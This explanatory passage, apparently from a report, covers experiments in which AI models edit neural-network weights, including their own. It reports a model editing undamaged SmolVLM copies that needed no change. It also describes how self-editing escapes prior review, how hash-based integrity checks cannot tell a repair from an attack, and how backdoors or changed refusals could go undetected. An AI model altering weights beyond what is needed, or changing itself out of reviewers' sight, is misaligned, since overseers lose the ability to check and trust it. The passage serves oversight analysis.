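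A model looking for damage may also edit healthy weights. Aluguvelly gave Astra six undamaged versions of SmolVLM and told it that an edit might be unnecessary. Astra edited two without the hint and all six with it, and average accuracy fell slightly in both cases. Fan and colleagues' repair task did not test this, because they told the editor that the copy was damaged.

### Giving a model write access to weights

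Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate the safety as well as the performance of every new version a model makes of itself, and that a person approve each version before use. Their own tests measured only accuracy and whether the model finished its answers, so those tests would not have detected a backdoor or a change in which requests the model refuses.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, points out that a model that edits its own weights is no longer the version that passed review. The newsroom had found no independent replication of the experiment by 26 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, some observers of the earlier blog post speculated that a future model could keep improving itself this way, but the post's examples involved models thousands of times smaller than Astra.

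Write access also complicates the integrity checks that operators already use. Any edit changes the hash, so operators cannot use it to tell a repair from an attack. They would have to review each edit and then compute a new reference hash.

An editor may not need write access. Aluguvelly had Astra write repair programs of about 100 lines, which he ran on other damaged versions of the same model without Astra. With the extra digits present, one such program restored 98.6% to 100% of the multiplied weights in three versions of SmolVLM. An operator could read and test such a program before running it. Testing would be essential, because another program, written from rounded weights, cut one LFM2-VL version's accuracy from 52.1% to 13.5%, mainly by making the model add text after its answers.
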